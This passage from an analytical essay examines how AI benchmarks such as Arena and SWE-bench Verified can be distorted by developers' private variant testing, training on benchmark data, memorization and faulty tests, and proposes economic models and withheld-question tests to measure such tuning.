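Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt and choose the better of two anonymous answers. It ranks models with a Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores, $R_A$ and $R_B$:

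$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

The leading models are close together. When Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the ranking for *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, the first model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, a lead of about 56 rating points.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers privately tested many variants on Arena, while the public saw only the score of the model they released. For January to March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

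*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test of how much luck matters, in which two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069 on LMArena, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the two margins of error overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. This is true, but a developer who publishes the better of two scores is exploiting that same noise.

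The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing and report about 100 points for ten variants in one passage but about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena estimates a gain of 11 points from testing 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports LMArena's smaller figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched rivals, the standard error is about 6 points, so the highest of 50 scores should be about 14 points above the model's true score. Near the top of the ranking, however, even an 11-point gain could move a model up about four places.

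The larger figures require variants that differ in quality. In the technical note *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that choosing a truly better variant is not a bias, because a benchmark is partly meant to help developers find their best model. This is a good reply if the score measures what Arena's visitors prefer, but a poor one if readers take it as a measure of general quality. According to an Arena statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), the Llama 4 model that Meta first entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further and concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find the answers.

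LMArena also points out that selection bias fades as new votes arrive. If the 3,000 votes from private testing still count, 3,000 fresh ones would halve an 11-point inflation. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. At that point, 6.6 of the 11 points would remain. Counting only fresh votes would remove the inflation entirely, but it would not satisfy Willison, who argues that publishing the other variants' scores would also help the public judge how well a developer is doing.

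Private testing also gives developers more of the prompts that Arena's visitors write. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of Arena's data. In an experiment, Singh's team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 Arena-style prompts, and a language model judges the answers, so LMArena is right that the result doesn't show how human votes would change. But the added data did little to improve the model's performance on other tasks, as one would expect if the model had mainly learned what Arena rewards.

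### Remembered problems and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, which Qiu also used, tests software repair. A system gets a description of each fault and passes if its new code satisfies tests it can't see. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having engineers remove unsuitable problems from an older benchmark, which left 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

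OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed, and faulty tests can cause those failures. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no system can solve them honestly, the highest score possible without cheating is 83.6%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

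OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Memorized details can help a model pass faulty tests. For example, one problem's tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes.

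GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These problems make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by about that much in the previous six months. Memorization could therefore explain a gain of that size, although OpenAI did not measure how much it contributed. Models could have memorized solutions without any strategy on the developers' part, since the projects are public and developers train their models on public code.

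Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a useful way to separate these problems from chance. They write a system's score as

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\varepsilon}{B}$$

where q is its real quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions distinguish between leading systems. The usual margin of error covers only the random noise. At 80.9% on 500 questions, that margin is 3.4 points, however many of the answers a system remembers.

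| Finding | Assumption it breaks | Effect of a larger sample from the same source |
|---|---|---|
| Developers choose among private scores | The developer would have published this score whatever it was | Shrinks the bias |
| Models train on Arena's prompts | Doing better on these prompts means doing better on other work | Doesn't help |
| Models remember SWE-bench problems | The system does equally well on similar problems it hasn't seen | Doesn't help if it has seen those too |
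| Tests reject correct solutions | The mark records whether the solution is right | Doesn't help |

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement after finding much less evidence that models had memorized its problems. Scores on the public part of that benchmark have also risen, from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited the benchmark in a similar way.

### Lucas and Goodhart

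In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of past statistical relations to predict the effects of new policies, because a new policy changes the choices that produced those relations. For example, past data may show that unemployment is low when inflation is high. But if a government raises inflation to create jobs, workers come to expect higher prices and demand higher wages, and the relation may no longer hold.

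A benchmark can fail in the same way. Suppose a developer can spend a month of engineering on either of two things. Making a model 1 point better at real work also raises its score by 1 point, while preparing it for the benchmark raises only its score, by 3 points. As long as customers choose models by trying them, developers work on real ability, and the score is a good guide to usefulness. If customers notice this and start buying whichever model scores highest, developers gain more by preparing models for the benchmark. Scores then rise three times as fast, but usefulness stops improving.

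Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy, made a similar observation in 1975. Singh and colleagues quote the popular version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law includes no estimate of how much worse the measure will get, or when. If scores continue to predict usefulness, a defender of the law can always reply that the pressure on them isn't yet strong enough.

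Lucas's argument adds a mechanism and suggests a remedy, which is to model developers' choices directly. A researcher who knows what preparation costs and what developers gain from a higher score can predict how much they will prepare, and the prediction could turn out to be wrong. Neither idea explains the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, which would reject correct solutions even if developers didn't care about their scores on the benchmark.

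### Models in which developers choose

*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) takes this approach. A designer chooses how much weight each question has in the score, and a laboratory then decides how to divide its effort. If v is the list of weights, A records how much each activity improves each answer and C records the activities' costs, the laboratory's best choice of effort is

$$a^* = C^{-1}A^{\top}v.$$

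Suppose half of a benchmark uses a familiar format and the other half uses a format that developers can't know in advance. A unit of work on reasoning raises the score on both halves by 1 point. A unit of practice with the familiar format raises only the first half by 1 point but takes a quarter of the resources. If the halves count equally, the formula gives 1 unit of work on reasoning and 2 of practice, so the score rises by 3 points on the first half and 1 on the second. If only the second half counts, developers stop practicing and do the same amount of work on reasoning. If the halves count equally and the reward for every point doubles, developers do twice as much of both, and the gap between the halves grows from 2 points to 4.

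In this model, a developer's reward depends on its own score, but on a leaderboard it also depends on its rivals' scores. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) analyses a game in which developers divide their investment among categories such as coding and mathematics to win as many comparisons as possible. If a tiny lead decides almost every comparison, the game may have no equilibrium unless developers randomise. When two developers are level, each gains by pulling slightly ahead, and one that has given up gains by overtaking the other.

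The model predicts that, under certain conditions, developers catch up in the categories where they trail. Raman and colleagues looked for this pattern in 106 changes of flagship model by 12 developers on Arena. For every 10 points further a developer trailed the best rival in a category, its next flagship improved by 4.8 points more there. Their checks suggest that noisy ratings alone don't explain this. They make no causal claim, and the pattern could also appear without a leaderboard, because weaknesses may be easier to fix than strengths are to extend. Their model also defines capability as whatever wins comparisons, so it can't distinguish tuning from real progress.

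Hays and colleagues analyze a formal model in which developers submit several public copies of the same AI model. Each copy has its own chance of a lucky score, so submitting copies can help when the AI model has a reasonable chance of coming first, but the advantage disappears as votes accumulate. Hays and colleagues propose that developers rank their own models in advance. If the votes contradict that order, all the models involved get the lowest of their scores. A lucky copy then helps only if the developer had already ranked it first, so submitting several copies is hardly better than submitting one.

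*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many of a benchmark's tasks a developer would have to train on to reach first place, assuming that training on a task makes its model the best at it. For the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, the median is 13 if the ranking uses average scores and 22 if it uses the share of rivals beaten on each task. A very high score on one task can make up for small deficits on many others when scores are averaged, but not when the ranking counts rivals beaten. The paper also describes a 2026 game by Yatong Chen, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt in which a designer sets the evaluation and developers then choose how much to invest in improvements that help only on the benchmark. Chen, Zhang and Hardt examine whether the game has an equilibrium and whether the resulting ranking reflects real capability.

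The table gives a testable implication of each model.

| Model | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* | Tuning increases with the reward for each point | The same tuning for obscure and valuable benchmarks |
| Raman and colleagues | Developers improve most where they trail | Equal improvement in every category |
| Hays and colleagues | Developers submit more near-copies when votes are few and the leaders are close | Just as many copies when votes are plentiful |
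| Gordienko and colleagues | If training costs are similar, more tuning for rankings that use averages | No difference between the two kinds of ranking |

### A test with withheld questions

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market for AI models and tracks the gap between their benchmark scores and how well they satisfy the customers whose needs the benchmark best matches. Researchers can look up the true capabilities of simulated models, and for real models they can use scores on questions that developers have never seen instead.

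To look for tuning, evaluators could write 1,000 questions, publish a random half, keep the rest secret, and test new systems on both halves. Random splitting was too easy a test of the margin of error, but it works well here because a system that was not tuned to the public questions should do equally well on both halves, apart from chance. A third set, also secret, would test the same ability in a new format. Practice with the old format improves scores on both halves of the original set, so only the third set can reveal it.

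The incentive model predicts that the gap between public and withheld scores will grow with the commercial value of a high ranking. Evaluators could test this by creating 20 benchmarks with public and withheld halves and promoting ten of them, chosen at random, with a prominent leaderboard, after checking that customers follow it. With 500 questions in each half and scores near 80%, the gap on a single benchmark would have to be about 7 points for evaluators to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Comparing the average gaps of the ten promoted benchmarks and the ten others would give the same chance of detecting a difference of about 3 points, if the gaps otherwise vary only randomly.

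*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) already reports a less direct test. It compares benchmarks for which at least one leading developer has published a result with benchmarks for which none has. The two groups gave similar estimates of the models' capabilities, and the differences were not much larger than random groupings would produce. This counts against large differences between developers in how much they tune for benchmarks. But the method estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores, so if every developer tuned equally for a benchmark, it would look easier. Developers may also tune for benchmarks whose results they don't report.

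NIST's July 2026 programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, could supply the withheld datasets for a better test. It began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tests (NIST 2026). The first three involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST's road map doesn't describe matching public datasets, so contributors would have to create and publish them before anyone could measure the gap between public and withheld scores. Rankings in these specialised fields probably have little commercial value for now, which would make them a useful low-stakes comparison.

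Participation is voluntary, so the developers with the largest gaps have the most reason to opt out. Keeping the questions secret also doesn't prevent a developer from submitting ten variants and releasing the one that scores best. NIST could address this by publishing every result, or by retesting the chosen variant on questions it held back.

### Innocent reasons for a gap

A higher score on public questions doesn't prove that a developer tuned its model to win a ranking.

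| Other reason for the gap | How to check |
|---|---|
| The withheld questions are harder | Split one set at random; for a new format, include systems trained before any of the questions existed |
| The developer ran the public test itself, with better instructions or more computing power | Have one evaluator run both tests in the same way |
| Researchers noticed the benchmark because its gap was unusually large | Choose the benchmarks before seeing any scores |
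| Developers practised a format that customers also use | Compare the systems on customers' own tasks |
| Public questions entered the training data by accident | Compare developers who gain little from the ranking |

The last explanation is the hardest to rule out, because it also predicts a larger gap for valuable benchmarks. People discuss a famous benchmark more and post more copies of its questions and answers, so a developer that never thought about the ranking would still collect more of those copies. Even randomly choosing which benchmarks to promote wouldn't rule it out, since promotion encourages discussion as well as tuning.

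Publicly funded developers could serve as a comparison group, much as the structural-genomics groups did for Hill and Stein. These developers also train on internet text but have less to gain commercially from a high rank. If their gap grows as much as the companies' gap when evaluators promote a benchmark, accidental exposure is enough to explain the growth. If only the companies' gap grows, deliberate tuning becomes more likely. The comparison should use models of similar size, because larger models tend to memorize more of their training data.
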